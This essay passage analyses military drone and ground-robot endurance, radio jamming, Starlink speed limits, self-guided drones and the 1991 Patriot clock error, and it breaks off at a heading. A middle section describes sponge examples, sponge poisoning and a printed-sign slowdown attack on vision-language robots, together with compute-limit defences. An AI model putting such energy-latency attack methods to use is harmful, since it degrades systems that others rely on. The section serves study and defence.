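Burning a kilogram of petrol releases about 12,000 watt-hours (Wh) of heat, while a kilogram of lithium-ion battery stores roughly 200 Wh. A small engine turns perhaps a fifth of that heat into motion, and an electric motor uses nearly all of the battery's energy, so fuel's practical advantage is closer to 12 to 1 than 60 to 1. A machine also gets lighter as it burns fuel, but not as it drains a battery. Armies still use batteries because electric motors are quiet and simple and give off little heat for thermal cameras to detect.

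On the ground, a robot's energy use depends mainly on its weight and the surface:

energy = *c* × *m* × *g* × *d*

Here *m* is the robot's mass, *g* is gravity (9.81 m/s²), *d* is the distance, and *c* is the rolling resistance, the force needed to keep the robot moving divided by its weight. If *c* is 0.05 on a firm track, a 500 kg robot with 3,000 Wh available uses 68 Wh per kilometre and can go 44 km. If mud raises *c* to 0.2, it can go only 11 km. Another 100 kg of armour or cargo cuts the range on the firm track to 37 km.

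Cold reduces the range further. The chemical reactions in a battery slow down and its internal resistance rises, so more of the energy turns to heat inside the battery, and the voltage falls to the cut-off point sooner. If cold reduced the capacity by 30 percent (an invented figure), the same robot would travel 31 km.

### Staying in the air

A hovering drone uses energy even when it goes nowhere. Its rotors hold it up by pushing air down. If the air passes through them at speed *v*, the lift is 2*ρAv*², where *ρ* is the density of the air and *A* is the total area the rotors sweep. The power is the lift multiplied by *v*. Setting the lift equal to the drone's weight, *mg*, gives the ideal hovering power:

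*P* = (*mg*)^(3/2) / √(2*ρA*)

With perfectly efficient motors and propellers, a 2 kg quadcopter with 0.2 square metres of rotor area would need about 124 watts (W) to hover in air of 1.225 kg per cubic metre. Real motors and propellers waste much of their power. At half efficiency, the drone needs about 250 W, and a 100 Wh battery lasts 24 minutes. Adding one kilogram of payload raises the power to about 456 W and cuts the flight to 13 minutes.

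A bigger battery extends flight time only up to a point, because a growing share of its energy goes into lifting the battery itself. Suppose the 100 Wh battery weighs half a kilogram and the rest of the drone 1.5 kg. Flight time peaks when the battery weighs twice as much as everything else, in this case 3 kg. The drone would then carry six times the energy but hover for only 43 minutes, assuming its motors could lift the added weight.

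The DJI Matrice 210, a commercial quadcopter, has a 349 Wh battery and flies for up to 33 minutes without a payload, according to *ReS2tAC* (2021), a study of computer vision on drones. That is an average power draw of 635 W.

Flying on wings takes much less power, because the motor has to overcome only drag. If an aircraft's lift is ten times its drag, a 2 kg machine flying at 20 metres per second needs about 39 W, or 78 W if its propulsion is 50% efficient. The same 100 Wh battery would last 76 minutes and carry it about 92 km.

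### What the computer uses

An onboard computer's weight usually shortens a drone's flight more than its electricity use does. The tiny quadcopter in *A 64mW DNN-based Visual Navigation Engine for Autonomous Nano-Drones* (2018) hovered for 440 seconds on one charge. Carrying a navigation computer that was switched off reduced this by 90 seconds to 350, and running the computer reduced it by another 10 seconds to 340.

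*ReS2tAC* found that an Nvidia computer on the Matrice drew at most 3.2 percent of the total power, shortening the flight by a minute or less. The share depends on the hardware, and *The Role of Compute in Autonomous Aerial Vehicles* (2019) gives a range of 3 to 24 percent for computers from small Nvidia boards to Intel i9 processors.

A faster computer can save energy. In a *MAVBench* (2019) test, making the processing five times faster cut a drone's energy use to roughly a quarter, because the rotors used most of the power and the drone finished sooner.

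### Endurance in 2026

The longest running times and ranges reported for ground robots come from machines that burn fuel. *VATAG Heavy-Duty UGV Now Capable of Continuous Operation for 12 Hours* (Safronov, 2026) reports that the Ukrainian VATAG can carry 2 tonnes, run for 12 hours and cover up to 100 km. It has a series hybrid drive, in which an engine turns a generator that powers electric motors to drive the wheels. These figures come from the manufacturer's own tests and imply an average speed of just over 8 km/h. The manufacturer also gives an operating temperature range of −20 to +50 °C, but the vehicle's driving range may be shorter than 100 km at the cold end.

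Among lighter machines, the Gnom L2 carries 210 kg and has a stated range of 50 km (TechRadar, *Ukraine's new robot mule can haul 210kg across rough ground*). Distances from actual missions are comparable. An amphibious robot covered 40 km on its first supply run (Mukhina, 2026, *Ukraine's new ground robot switches from land to water in seconds*). Another robot drove almost 20 km without anyone steering it, along a route that troops had already scanned by laser (Mukhina, 2026, *Ukrainian troops scan the route with a laser, build a 3D map*). Both robots may be able to travel farther.

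A long mission can use up a robot's power even if the route is short, because a robot that is hiding still has to power its radio and cameras. The Bizon rescue covered a short route but took half a day. According to *'Not 300 but almost'* (Amir, 2026), an armed robot called the Droid TW 12.7 held a position for 45 days, but "two days at a time". If that means its crew serviced it every two days, they did so about 22 times.

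Attack drones have gained the most range. The Vyriy 15, an FPV drone in the $500 class, reportedly hit Russian supply targets 110 km away, about six times the earlier range (Amir, 2026, *Price of record-breaking Ukraine AI FPV drone slashed to $500*). At 100 km/h such a flight takes over an hour, so this record is a poor guide to an ordinary FPV drone's range. The winged Baton has a stated range of 90 km (Mukhina, 2026, *Ukraine has wrecked more than 100,000 Russian vehicles by hitting the roads*). Neither kind of drone has to return, so each can fly twice as far out as it could if it had to come back on the same battery.

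Boats such as the Magura V7 can wait for days, since water holds them up for nothing.

### Drones that land and wait

An FPV drone can save energy in a similar way by landing beside a road and switching off its motors. Ukrainians call such a drone a *zhdun*, or "waiter". bigmir)net's *Боєць ЗСУ збив ворожий FPV-"ждун" у момент атаки* (2026) describes Ukrainian soldiers who stopped their pickup a few metres from a Russian *zhdun* lying in ambush. One soldier shot the drone down as it attacked.

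How long a drone can wait depends on what it leaves switched on. In *Is the edge really necessary for drone computing offloading?* (2024), a small computer with a vision chip and a webcam drew about 5.7 W. If the 2 kg quadcopter keeps half of its 100 Wh battery for the attack, the other 50 Wh would run that equipment for nearly nine hours. Hovering would use the same energy in 12 minutes. A video transmitter or a cold night would shorten the wait, and a drone that turns its camera on only occasionally could wait longer.

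The main consequence for the defender is that the attacker no longer has to time the drone's flight to coincide with passing vehicles. A convoy that checks the sky for drones can still miss one sitting in the grass.

### Generators and spare batteries as targets

All these machines depend on electricity or fuel that somebody has to bring forward. According to Bidochko, trucks take supplies, including batteries and generators, to distribution points in the rear, then smaller vehicles and finally soldiers on foot carry them to the front. Each transfer reduces the load and creates a pattern of movement that Russian reconnaissance can detect. Drones make the problem worse because they force units to scatter, and scattered units need more batteries.

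Robots now carry much of this freight. Monthly robot deliveries in Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade rose from 30 tonnes in January 2025 to 300 tonnes a year later, and in the 21st Unmanned Systems Regiment robots handle up to 90 percent of deliveries. If a unit that relies this heavily on robots loses its charging points, it may also lose its means of fetching new batteries.

Ukraine's ground robots need little electricity in total. They ran about 811 missions a day in August 2026. If each mission used 3 kWh (an assumed figure), the fleet would need about 2,400 kWh a day, which twenty 5 kW generators could supply by running non-stop. Spreading that supply over many small sites near the front is harder. Generators give off heat, noise and exhaust, and crews keep coming and going, so a charging point is easier to find than the robots it serves.

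Spare batteries are a target too. Swapping a battery takes minutes, while charging one can take hours, so crews keep several in rotation. To keep one drone in the air continuously, a crew needs

number of batteries = 1 + charging time / flight time

If a drone flies for 24 minutes on a battery that takes 60 minutes to recharge, its crew needs four batteries to keep it flying continuously (84 / 24 = 3.5, rounded up). A strike that burns three of the four leaves the drone undamaged but able to fly for only 24 minutes out of every 84.

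Drones also depend on the factories that make their battery cells. China makes most of the world's lithium-ion cells, so a Chinese export ban could ground drones that air defences had failed to stop.

### Inputs that make a computer waste energy

An attacker can also target the computer's energy use. In *Sponge Examples*, Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues (2020) showed that two inputs of the same size can make a neural network use very different amounts of time and energy. They searched for the most demanding inputs and called them sponge examples, because they soak up energy. Their white-box method used the model's weights, and their black-box method was a genetic algorithm, which tries many inputs, measures how long each takes, and creates new ones from the slowest.

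Language models were very vulnerable. They process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and more tokens require more computation. The word "Athazagoraphobia" takes four tokens, but with one wrong letter it takes seven, because the model has to split it into smaller pieces to match its dictionary. Longer outputs add even more computation, since the model runs again for every token it produces. Sponge examples often raised energy use and delay about thirtyfold. One 50-character input slowed Microsoft's online translator from 1 millisecond to 6 seconds.

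Image models are less vulnerable to these attacks because they do roughly the same amount of work on every picture. Some chips save energy by skipping multiplications by zero, and a sponge image leaves fewer zeros to skip. *The Impact of Uniform Inputs on Activation Sparsity and Energy-Latency Attacks* (2024) found that simpler attacks using plain, uniform images worked about as well and took a fraction of the computing time. The increase in energy use is small in any case. The survey *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites a later study that measured at most about 3 percent more energy use on image classifiers and could not reproduce the original results.

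Researchers have since found bigger effects in systems whose workload depends on what the camera sees. The survey collects these measurements:

| System under attack | Measured increase |
|---|---|
| Translation model, one character or token changed | More than 30 times the battery drain on a mobile device |
| Models that describe images, altered image | Output about 8 times longer; delay 2 to 24 times longer |
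| Models that describe video, one patch for all videos | Output more than 205 times longer; delay more than 15 times longer |
| Software that tracks objects, on an Nvidia robot computer | Tracking time per frame from 3.27 to 139.90 milliseconds |

In the attack on tracking software, altered images make the detector report many objects that are not there. The tracker then has to compare every new detection with every object it is already following, and the false detections accumulate from frame to frame.

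Many of these attacks need information that an enemy would struggle to get. *ChronoPatch* (2026), which attacks image-describing models from outside, notes that an earlier "black-box" method still relied on the model's numerical scores for each token, which a robot does not show to people near it. An attacker can also build in the waste beforehand. Cinà, Demontis and colleagues (2022) did this in *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning* by tampering with a few training updates. In a simulated chip, energy use rose by up to 57 percent on every input, with little loss of accuracy.

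### Can such an attack drain a robot?

A sponge example, an input designed to waste energy, probably could not drain a flying robot's battery. It uses thirty times the energy mainly because the computer runs for longer, and a chip can draw only so much power at a time. On the Matrice, running the computer at its highest power setting shortens the flight by about a minute, so no input could shorten it by more than that. Adding 3 percent to the computer's consumption would shorten the flight by about two seconds.

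The drone waiting by the road is more exposed, because its motors are off and the computer and camera use most of the power. If wasted computation doubled their consumption, the nine-hour wait would shrink to four and a half. But the attacker would have to show the drone the right image without knowing where it is.

Delay is the more serious danger. *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (Han, Wu and Chen, 2026) describes the closest thing to a field test on a language-using robot. The researchers put a printed sign about 1.9 metres from a camera on a small robotic vehicle in an office. The sign's text led image-interpreting models to reason at length about problems unrelated to the scene. One model took 4.74 times as long to answer, and two others took about twice as long. Random text had almost no effect in a separate test on road images.

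The experiment used a stationary vehicle and measured response delay and output length, but not battery drain. In one of the road-image examples, the model took 8.2 seconds to answer with random text in view and 47.7 seconds with the attack. Even the shorter delay is too long for steering a vehicle, though a model that slow might still plan a route or choose a task.

Gu and colleagues also describe false messages between cooperating vehicles that raised processing time above three seconds per frame on a real vehicle testbed. None of the attacks on machine perception they compared had undergone a full road test, and there is no public case of anyone using one against a military robot.

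The simplest defence is a hard limit on how much work the computer may do for one input. This works even if the robot does not recognise the attack, whereas asking a language model to be brief does not guarantee a short answer. The limit has to apply before the step that needs the most computation, since discarding surplus results afterwards does not undo the work. In one test, a defence built around such limits cut tracking time under attack from 139.90 milliseconds to 6.27. It did not restore the tracker's accuracy, and a limit set too low can make a robot ignore real objects in a crowded scene.

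### Turchin's argument about range

Short battery life has also featured in the debate over whether small drones could become weapons of mass destruction. In *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?* (2018), Alexey Turchin asked what it would take for drones like those in the film *Slaughterbots* to kill everyone. At $30 each, one drone for each of 10 billion people would cost at least $300 billion. Their batteries would last around 10 minutes, enough to fly 1 to 2 km, so someone would have to carry them close to every target, and the carriers would cost more than the drones. He concluded that the drones of the time posed no global risk and would need a range of more than 1,000 km, possibly with the help of carriers, to pose one.

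Ten minutes was a fair estimate of flight time for very small drones, since the nano-drone lasted 440 seconds. Turchin did not expect this limit to last, and he proposed three ways around it.

**Small engines.** Turchin thought that a small drone could fly about 1,000 km on fuel, hundreds of times further than on a battery. He cited a claim that a fingernail-sized engine was 700 times more energy efficient than batteries. That cannot be right by weight, because petrol holds only about 60 times as much energy as a lithium battery of the same weight, and the engine wastes most of it. If the gain after those losses were twelvefold, a drone that flies 2 km on a battery would fly 24 km on fuel. Engines now power Russia's long-range drones and robots such as the VATAG, but these are large machines, and nothing like a 100-gram drone with a 1,000 km range has appeared.

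**Solar charging.** He expected solar-powered drones to rest most of the time, cover perhaps 10 km a day and be unable to cross oceans. Simple arithmetic supports this. A 0.1-square-metre panel that converts 20 percent of full sunlight produces 20 W, so it takes five hours to recharge a 100 Wh battery, which is enough for one 24-minute hover. Solar power would suit a drone waiting in ambush better than one that is moving, but there is little public evidence of its use in combat.

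**Carriers.** Carriers have been used on the battlefield, at least on a small scale. The boat that landed a robot on the Kinburn Spit did what Turchin described, taking a short-range machine to a place it could not have reached alone. Turchin also noted a limit to this method, since a billion drones of 100 grams each would weigh 100,000 tonnes and only cargo ships could move them.

He was also right about computers. In 2018 the best self-driving systems used around 500 W and weighed kilograms, and he expected a version small enough for drones to take at least five to ten years. *Is the edge really necessary for drone computing offloading?* cites measurements showing that two Nvidia boards used 8 and 15 W while running a detector. Eight years after his forecast, DroneXL's *Nvidia Chip Guided the Russian AI Drone That Killed Three Ukrainians* (2026) identified the computer in the drone that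 struck Zaporizhzhia as an Nvidia Jetson Orin.

If the Vyriy 15 report is accurate, a cheap drone can now fly at least 55 times as far as Turchin assumed, but that is still only about a ninth of the distance he thought a global threat would need. The drone costs $500, about 17 times as much as his $30 drone. At that price, his 10 billion drones would cost $5 trillion, so the extra range has made the scenario less affordable.

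## Cutting the radio link, from 1943 to 2026

In the summer of 1943 German bombers began attacking Allied ships with two kinds of radio-guided bomb. The Fritz X was a heavy armour-piercing bomb that fell steeply, and the Hs 293 was a small winged glider with a rocket motor. An airman in the bomber watched a flare in the bomb's tail and used a joystick to steer the bomb by radio. On 9 September 1943 Fritz X bombs sank the Italian battleship *Roma*, which was sailing to join the Allies after Italy's surrender.

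The first Allied jammers did little good because the Allies did not yet know which frequencies to jam. Jamming means transmitting noise strong enough that the receiver loses the signal. The bombs used 18 channels near 49 MHz so that several bombers could attack at once without steering each other's bombs, and a jammer's crew had to find the right channel while the bomb was in the air. Britain's Type 650 jammer made this search unnecessary by transmitting on 3 MHz, the internal frequency to which every German receiver converted its channel. By the Normandy landings in June 1944 the guided bombs were achieving little, partly because of jamming and partly because Allied fighters shot down the bombers. German engineers also developed a wire-guided Hs 293, but it never entered service.

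An enemy can also leave a link working and intercept what it carries. In December 2009 the Wall Street Journal reported that militants in Iraq had recorded live video from American Predator drones using SkyGrabber, a $26 program for downloading satellite data. American troops found the recordings on captured laptops. The Predators sent their video unencrypted, and US officials had known of the weakness since the Bosnian war in the 1990s. Nothing suggested that the militants could steer the drones, but they could see which houses and roads the Americans were watching.

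Encryption protects a radio link from eavesdroppers, who receive only noise without the key. It does not prevent jamming, because a jammer can drown out a signal without decoding it. Many cheap FPV drones in Ukraine still send unencrypted analogue video, and soldiers on both sides carry receivers that display it, so a soldier who recognises his own trench on the screen has a few seconds to take cover.

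### The arithmetic of jamming

A radio signal weakens with the square of the distance, like the pulse of a microwave weapon. Whether a jammer wins depends on how its power compares with the operator's at the receiver. In free space, with equal antennas, the ratio is

jammer / signal = (*P*ⱼ / *P*ₜ) × (*d*ₜ / *d*ⱼ)²

Here *P*ⱼ and *P*ₜ are the powers of the jammer and the operator's transmitter, and *d*ⱼ and *d*ₜ are their distances from the receiver. Suppose an operator with a 1 W transmitter is 5 km from a drone, and a 10 W jammer is 2 km from it. The ratio is 10 × (5/2)² = 62.5, with a factor of 10 from the jammer's greater power and a factor of 6.25 from its shorter distance. Engineers usually give such ratios in decibels (dB), where every 10 dB is a factor of ten, so the jammer's advantage is about 18 dB.

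The same jammer has less effect on the drone's video, because the video receiver is beside the operator. If the operator, drone and jammer are in a straight line, the jammer is 7 km from that receiver. With a 1 W transmitter on the drone, the ratio falls to 10 × (5/7)² ≈ 5. However, video needs a cleaner signal because it carries far more data than steering commands.

Radio links to ground robots are more vulnerable. Close to flat ground, the reflected wave partly cancels the direct one, so at long range the received power falls roughly with the fourth power of the distance. In the first example, the ratio would be about 390, or 26 dB. Hills and buildings can also block the operator's signal, even without jamming.

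### Hopping, aiming and relaying

The simplest way to counter a jammer is to transmit with more power, but the operator in the example above would need 62.5 W just to match it, and a stronger signal is easier to trace. Powerful jammers can be traced in the same way, because they are also transmitters. *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine*, from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, reports that by August 2025 Russian forces were increasingly using drones to systematically find Ukrainian drone pilots and jammer positions.

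With frequency hopping, the radios of the operator and the drone switch channels many times a second in a secret order that they share. A jammer that can't follow the switches must spread its power across all the channels. The table shows a drone flying straight from the operator's 1 W radio towards the 10 W jammer, which is 7 km from the operator.

| Drone's distance from the jammer | Jammer-to-signal ratio, one channel | Ratio with hopping over 100 channels |
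|---|---|---|
| 5 km | 1.6 | 0.016 |
| 2 km | 62.5 | 0.6 |
| 1 km | 360 | 3.6 |
| 500 m | 1,690 | 17 |
| 100 m | 47,610 | 476 |

Hopping lets the drone fly about 3.6 km further before the jammer's signal matches the operator's, but it can't protect the link over the last kilometre. The jammer can also concentrate its power on part of the band. At 2 km it could match the operator's signal on 62 channels, leaving 38 clear. Steering commands might still get through because the radio can repeat them, but the video would break up.

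Some armies were late to learn the value of frequency hopping. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, an interview-based study from a Washington think tank, reports that in 2022 Russian jammers cut the communications and shortened the range of the X2, a drone from the American company Skydio that used fixed frequencies. Skydio had designed the X2 around US military requirements from the early 2010s, when the expected enemies in Iraq and Afghanistan did little jamming. The company's staff made more than 30 trips to Ukraine while they developed a replacement.

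A directional antenna concentrates the operator's power in a beam. If it makes the signal 16 times stronger towards the drone, the ratio of 62.5 falls to about 4. A directional antenna on the drone also helps, because it picks up less noise from the jammer's direction. But the beam has to stay on target, which is difficult when the drone is weaving through trees.

A relay shortens the distance the operator's signal has to cover. If a second drone with a 1 W transmitter hovers 1 km behind the first, the jamming-to-signal ratio at the first drone drops from 62.5 to 2.5. But the relay also has to receive the operator's signal. It is 4 km from the operator and 3 km from the jammer, so the ratio there is about 18 on the same frequency. The relay therefore needs a better antenna, a separate frequency or a position behind a hill that shields it from the jammer.

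### Ten thousand drones a month

In 2023 the Royal United Services Institute estimated that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month from all causes. The institute's researchers, who interviewed Ukrainian officers, said interference with satellite navigation contributed to the losses but did not say how many drones it brought down.

Russia reportedly had roughly one large electronic-warfare system for every 10 km of front, usually about 7 km behind it, and Ukrainian forces believed that every Russian platoon had at least one smaller device. The small ones may matter more to an FPV drone, because the power it receives from a jammer falls with the square of the distance. A 10 W jammer 500 metres away delivers as much power as a 1,960 W jammer 7 km away.

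### The return of the cable

A wire has been the surest protection from jamming since 1943, and in 2024 drones that trail an optical fibre began to spread along the front. Russian crews used them in the fighting in Russia's Kursk region that summer and autumn, and Ukrainian manufacturers soon followed. The drone carries the spool and unwinds the fibre as it flies, so it doesn't have to drag kilometres of fibre through vegetation. The fibre carries commands to the drone and a sharp picture back to the operator, even when the drone is below the treetops, where a radio link often fails. The drone also emits no radio signal that a soldier's detector could pick up.

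The fibre's length sets the drone's range. Spools of 10 km were common at first, and by 2025 some held 20 km or more. Bare fibre weighs roughly 65 grams per kilometre, so 20 km of it weighs about 1.3 kg without the casing. If a 10 km spool weighs 1 kg with its casing, it would cut the hovering time of the 2 kg quadcopter described earlier from 24 minutes to 13. Flying 10 km at 50 km/h takes 12 minutes, which leaves little time to search for a target. A longer spool needs a bigger drone, which is easier to see and hit.

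The pilot also has to avoid sharp turns and circling back, which can snag or snap the fibre. Other drones, vehicles and shellfire can cut it where it lies. If the fibre catches the sunlight, it can lead the enemy back towards the launch site. These drawbacks are tolerable for a drone that flies once in one direction, but a supply robot that has to return along the same track is more likely to drive over its own cable.

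### Starshield's speed limits

Long-range drones can't trail a cable for 200 km, so many use satellites. Starlink, SpaceX's internet network, resists jamming largely because its terminals aim a narrow beam at satellites overhead and pick up little noise from the ground, but Russia is still trying to jam it. The First Azov Corps, part of Ukraine's National Guard, used Starlink to extend the reach of its strike drones to as much as 150 miles (240 km), according to *Ukraine Says Starshield Disruptions Are Back As U.S. Negotiators Meet With Putin* (Altman, 2026). Ukraine also puts the terminals on boats and ground robots, and *Ukraine's army is turning Humvees into remote-controlled vehicles connected by Starlink* (Amir, 2026) describes their use on converted Humvees.

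Russian drone crews used Starlink too. In late 2025 the Rubikon unit was using video-guided drones to hit moving vehicles on the highway from Pokrovsk to Dnipro, Ukraine's main supply route in the western Donbas. In response, speed limits on Starlink terminals took effect in early 2026, according to Meduza's *How Ukraine’s military uses Starlink* (2026). Ukrainian drones could still fly fast because they had access to Starshield, SpaceX's network for governments and armed forces. Germany pays for Ukraine's current contract, which runs until April 2027, according to Militarnyi's *Restrictions on Starlink* (2026).

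On 14 October 2026 Ukrainian units found that Starshield terminals were also losing their connection when moving fast. A presidential adviser put the cut-off at 160 km/h. The Straits Times' *Ukraine says SpaceX limits Starlink operations, disrupting military* (2026) quotes a corps in the south-east that had 10- to 20-second dropouts at only 110–120 km/h and had to cancel missions. At that speed a drone covers 300 to 670 metres before its pilot can see again. Other units lost contact at 72 to 75 km/h, slow enough to affect ordinary reconnaissance drones.

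Meduza's *Ukrainian troops lost Starlink access for a day* (2026) reports that Ukraine's Defence Ministry announced the next morning that the system was working again, but Militarnyi found that it had still not fully recovered on 16 October. The outage was partial. *Starlink limit hits Ukraine's drones. The battlefield depends on SpaceX* (Marszałkowski, 2026) reports that it affected terminals in motion, while the rest of the Ukrainian army's Starlink service stayed on. The drones could still navigate, but they had lost the link that carried their pilots' commands and video, which is usually enough to end the mission of a drone chasing a moving truck.

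The limit returned in November. President Zelensky said on the 12th that for several days Starshield had been cutting out above 161 km/h along the whole front and over occupied territory. A SpaceX official replied, "There has been no change."

*100% of Starshield missions were failing by day three* (Katola, 2026) reports a claim by a Ukrainian official, whom Axios did not name, that the limit affected 10 percent of missions on the first day, 50 percent on the second and 100 percent on the third. These figures need care, as retellings disagree about which missions they cover. Kommersant's *Axios узнал о сорванных операциях ВСУ из-за новых ограничений Starshield* (2026) connects them with strikes on Russian territory, but Starlink doesn't work inside Russia. The headline of *Обмеження Starshield зривають 100% місій із перехоплення дронів* (2026) limits the 100 percent figure to missions to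 intercept drones, which makes more sense because strike drones were evidently still flying. Rob Lee, a military analyst, told Altman that crews had to fly some strike drones more slowly and that Russian interceptors were catching more of them.

Such a limit affects interceptor drones most because they have to catch other aircraft. A drone that must stay below 161 km/h can't chase down even a propeller-driven target flying at 180 km/h, and Russia's jet-powered Geran-5 can reach 600 km/h. Zelensky said that some Russian strikes had already got through for this reason. The limit probably had little effect on ground robots, since few of them ever reach 70 km/h, but a complete shutdown would affect them too.

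### Who set the limit

The cause of the October limit was still in dispute at the beginning of December. Elon Musk said afterwards that the US government owns and controls Starshield and that the military, and ultimately the president, decides on any restriction. An anonymous White House official denied any involvement, but Reuters' sources traced the order to the White House. The Wall Street Journal reported that Musk had given it. A Ukrainian charity's head of drone technology told Militarnyi that he could not rule out a software fault. By 2 December, according to *Who capped Ukraine's Starshield?* (Vivdych, 2026), Kyiv was saying that SpaceX had cited a technical issue, and Musk was saying that he had restricted only Starlink.

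The suspected motive is American pressure on Ukraine, in October to stop bombing Russian oil refineries and in November to accept peace terms. The drones that attack refineries don't use Starlink, which weakens the refinery theory, but Washington could still have restricted something else as a warning.

The 161 km/h limit is a better clue, because it is about 100 miles per hour and a random fault would be unlikely to produce so round a figure. Somebody had probably put that limit into the software, but may not have meant it to apply to Ukraine's military accounts. The same network was already limiting other users by speed, and a mistake in the list of exempt terminals could look much like a deliberate restriction to soldiers at the front.

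The effect on a drone unit is the same whoever was responsible. Frequency hopping can't stop the network's owner, or the owner's government, from changing the service. One large Ukrainian arms maker is reconsidering its reliance on Starlink, but the alternatives have "massive drawbacks", according to Altman (2026), in *Major Ukrainian Arms Maker Rethinking Future Reliance On Starlink*. Ukraine is also building its own satellite network, though its officials admit it won't come close to replacing SpaceX's.

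### A robot with no link to jam

Antennas, cables and satellites protect the link. Makers of guidance software have a strong case for removing the need for it, at least at the end of the flight.

Jamming is worst near the target, where the defender puts the jammers. In the table above, the ratio on one channel rises from 62.5 at 2 km to 47,610 at 100 metres, and no practical radio can make up that difference. An attack drone also descends as it nears the target, so hills and buildings block its signal just when the pilot most needs to steer. Once locked on, onboard guidance can steer the drone into the target without the radio link, however strong the jamming is.

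Besides resisting jamming, a drone that has stopped transmitting gives the enemy no signal to detect or trace to its pilot. Officials in Washington can't slow it down either. Training on such a system takes between half an hour and a day, according to CSIS, so a unit that loses its best pilots can replace them quickly.

CSIS reports that automatic guidance raises the hit rate from around 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent, and that a unit needs one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. The two sets of figures agree with each other. If each drone has the same chance of hitting, then

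average drones per hit = 1 / hit rate

which gives five to ten drones without guidance and fewer than two with it. At 15 percent and 75 percent, the guided drone is the better buy as long as it costs less than five times as much as the unguided one.

Because of these numbers, Ukraine's forces began buying 10,000 drones with AI guidance in 2024, about 0.5 percent of the nearly 2 million drones that the country built that year. The guidance requires adding a part the size of a bar of soap. Breaking Defense (2025) reports an estimate by Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the CSIS study, that the military wanted guidance on at least half of the drones it bought in 2025. The article describes the result as "easily a twelve-fold increase in killing power", which looks too high. If half of a fleet hits 75 percent of the time and the other half 15 percent, the average is 45 percent, which is still a large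 improvement at about three times the old rate.

The hit rates are less reliable than they look. They come from interviews with Ukrainian officials and companies that sell the software, and no published trial has compared guided and unguided drones against the same targets on the same days. CSIS also notes that Ukrainian forces expect a guided drone to strike within a "reasonable radius" of the target, which is a loose standard if the target is a tank. The low rate for unguided drones reflects unskilled pilots as well as jamming, so guidance would bring some of the improvement even without jamming. Even if fair testing showed an advantage much smaller than four or five to one, the software could still be worth buying.

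The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* found in June 2025 that Russia and Ukraine were still adding only limited machine-learning functions, such as target locking, as they worked toward drones that run fully on AI. Even the drones with high hit rates had a pilot for most of the flight.

### What a self-guided drone still needs

A drone that guides itself on the final approach needs its radio link until the software has locked on. CSIS puts the lock-on distance at 1 km on average in combat and up to 2 km in good conditions. In the table, the frequency-hopping radio still works against the jammer at 2 km but not at 1 km. A drone that locks on at the average distance may therefore lose contact with its pilot before he has chosen a target. Better radios complement better guidance, because a link that lasts another kilometre gives the software time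 to take over.

Removing the pilot solves this, but everything the pilot knew must then be loaded before launch. The drone also has to determine its position, and an enemy can falsify satellite navigation. Skydio's newer drone, the X10D, can navigate by comparing camera images instead. At first this worked only below 30 metres, because from higher up the software could not find enough visible detail to hold its course. The company later raised the limit to 300 metres.

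A self-guided drone also depends on its cameras. Fog, rain, snow and darkness make them less effective, and a smoke screen can blind them. The drone's software must distinguish a real tank from an inflatable copy, and an enemy can design an object's appearance to deceive a detector. Nets and microwave weapons work on self-guided drones as they do on any others.

A drone without a link can't take new orders. If the unit's own infantry captures the target after launch, or an ambulance stops beside it, nobody can call the drone back. It can't report what it hit either, so the commander may have to send a second drone with a working link to find out.

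Makers of autonomous drones depend on suppliers too. A drone that replaces its pilot with a computer needs more electronics than a piloted one, and China has banned the sale of key drone components and microelectronics to Ukraine. The software also goes out of date as the enemy changes its camouflage. CSIS found that recognition models need a steady supply of new battlefield data, and much of it comes from the video of drones that still have a radio link.

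## Faults and security holes in the code, from 1991 to 2026

A drone with no radio link depends entirely on its own code, which can fail without enemy interference. The best-documented fatal case involved a missile battery rather than a robot. On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit an American barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. A Patriot air-defence battery guarding the nearby air base did not fire. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the auditors of the US Congress, traces the failure to the way the battery's computer kept time.

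After the Patriot's radar detects a possible Scud, the computer uses the missile's speed and the time of the detection to predict where it will appear next. The system then searches only the part of the sky around that position, called the range gate. An error in the time puts the range gate in the wrong place.

The clock counted tenths of a second as whole numbers, so the software had to multiply the count by 0.1 to get seconds. In binary, 0.1 never ends (0.000110011001100...), just as a third never ends in decimals. The Patriot stored numbers in 24 bits and dropped the rest. Skeel, in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*, calculates that the dropped digits were worth 0.1 × 2⁻²⁰ seconds, or about 0.000000095 seconds per tick. In 100 hours the clock ticks 3.6 million times:

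3,600,000 × 0.0000000954 s ≈ 0.34 s

The battery at Dhahran had been running for just over 100 hours. GAO lists how far the gate moves as the hours pass:

| Hours since the last restart | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

These distances imply a Scud flying at 2,000 metres per second. At the Mach 5 that GAO gives elsewhere in the report, the last figure would be about 575 metres, which would not change the outcome. Israeli crews had measured a 20 percent shift after eight hours, so the gate was about 275 metres across, and a target at its centre would fall outside it after about 20 hours. By the time of the attack, the gate had shifted by two and a half times its width.

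Skeel found that an incomplete repair kept the small timing error from cancelling out. Tracking depends on the time between two radar pulses, and if both times are wrong by one part in a million, so is the difference. Programmers had added a more accurate time conversion to cope with fast missiles, but in only some of the half-dozen places that needed it, so the computer was subtracting a time with the error from a time without it.

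The Army had two weeks' warning from the Israeli data, which arrived on 11 February. Corrected software was ready on the 16th but did not reach Dhahran until the 26th, the day after the attack. The Army had designed the Patriot to shoot at aircraft in Europe and to move every few hours, and its officials assumed that nobody would run one for days. On the 21st the Army warned crews about "very long run times" without saying how long that was. Restarting the computer takes 60 to 90 seconds and sets the clock back to zero, so a restart every eight hours would have interrupted operation for at most 18 minutes in 100 hours. Earlier delivery of the software might not have saved the barracks, since Skeel notes serious doubts about whether Patriots could hit Scuds at all.

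### From the date line to the drone boats

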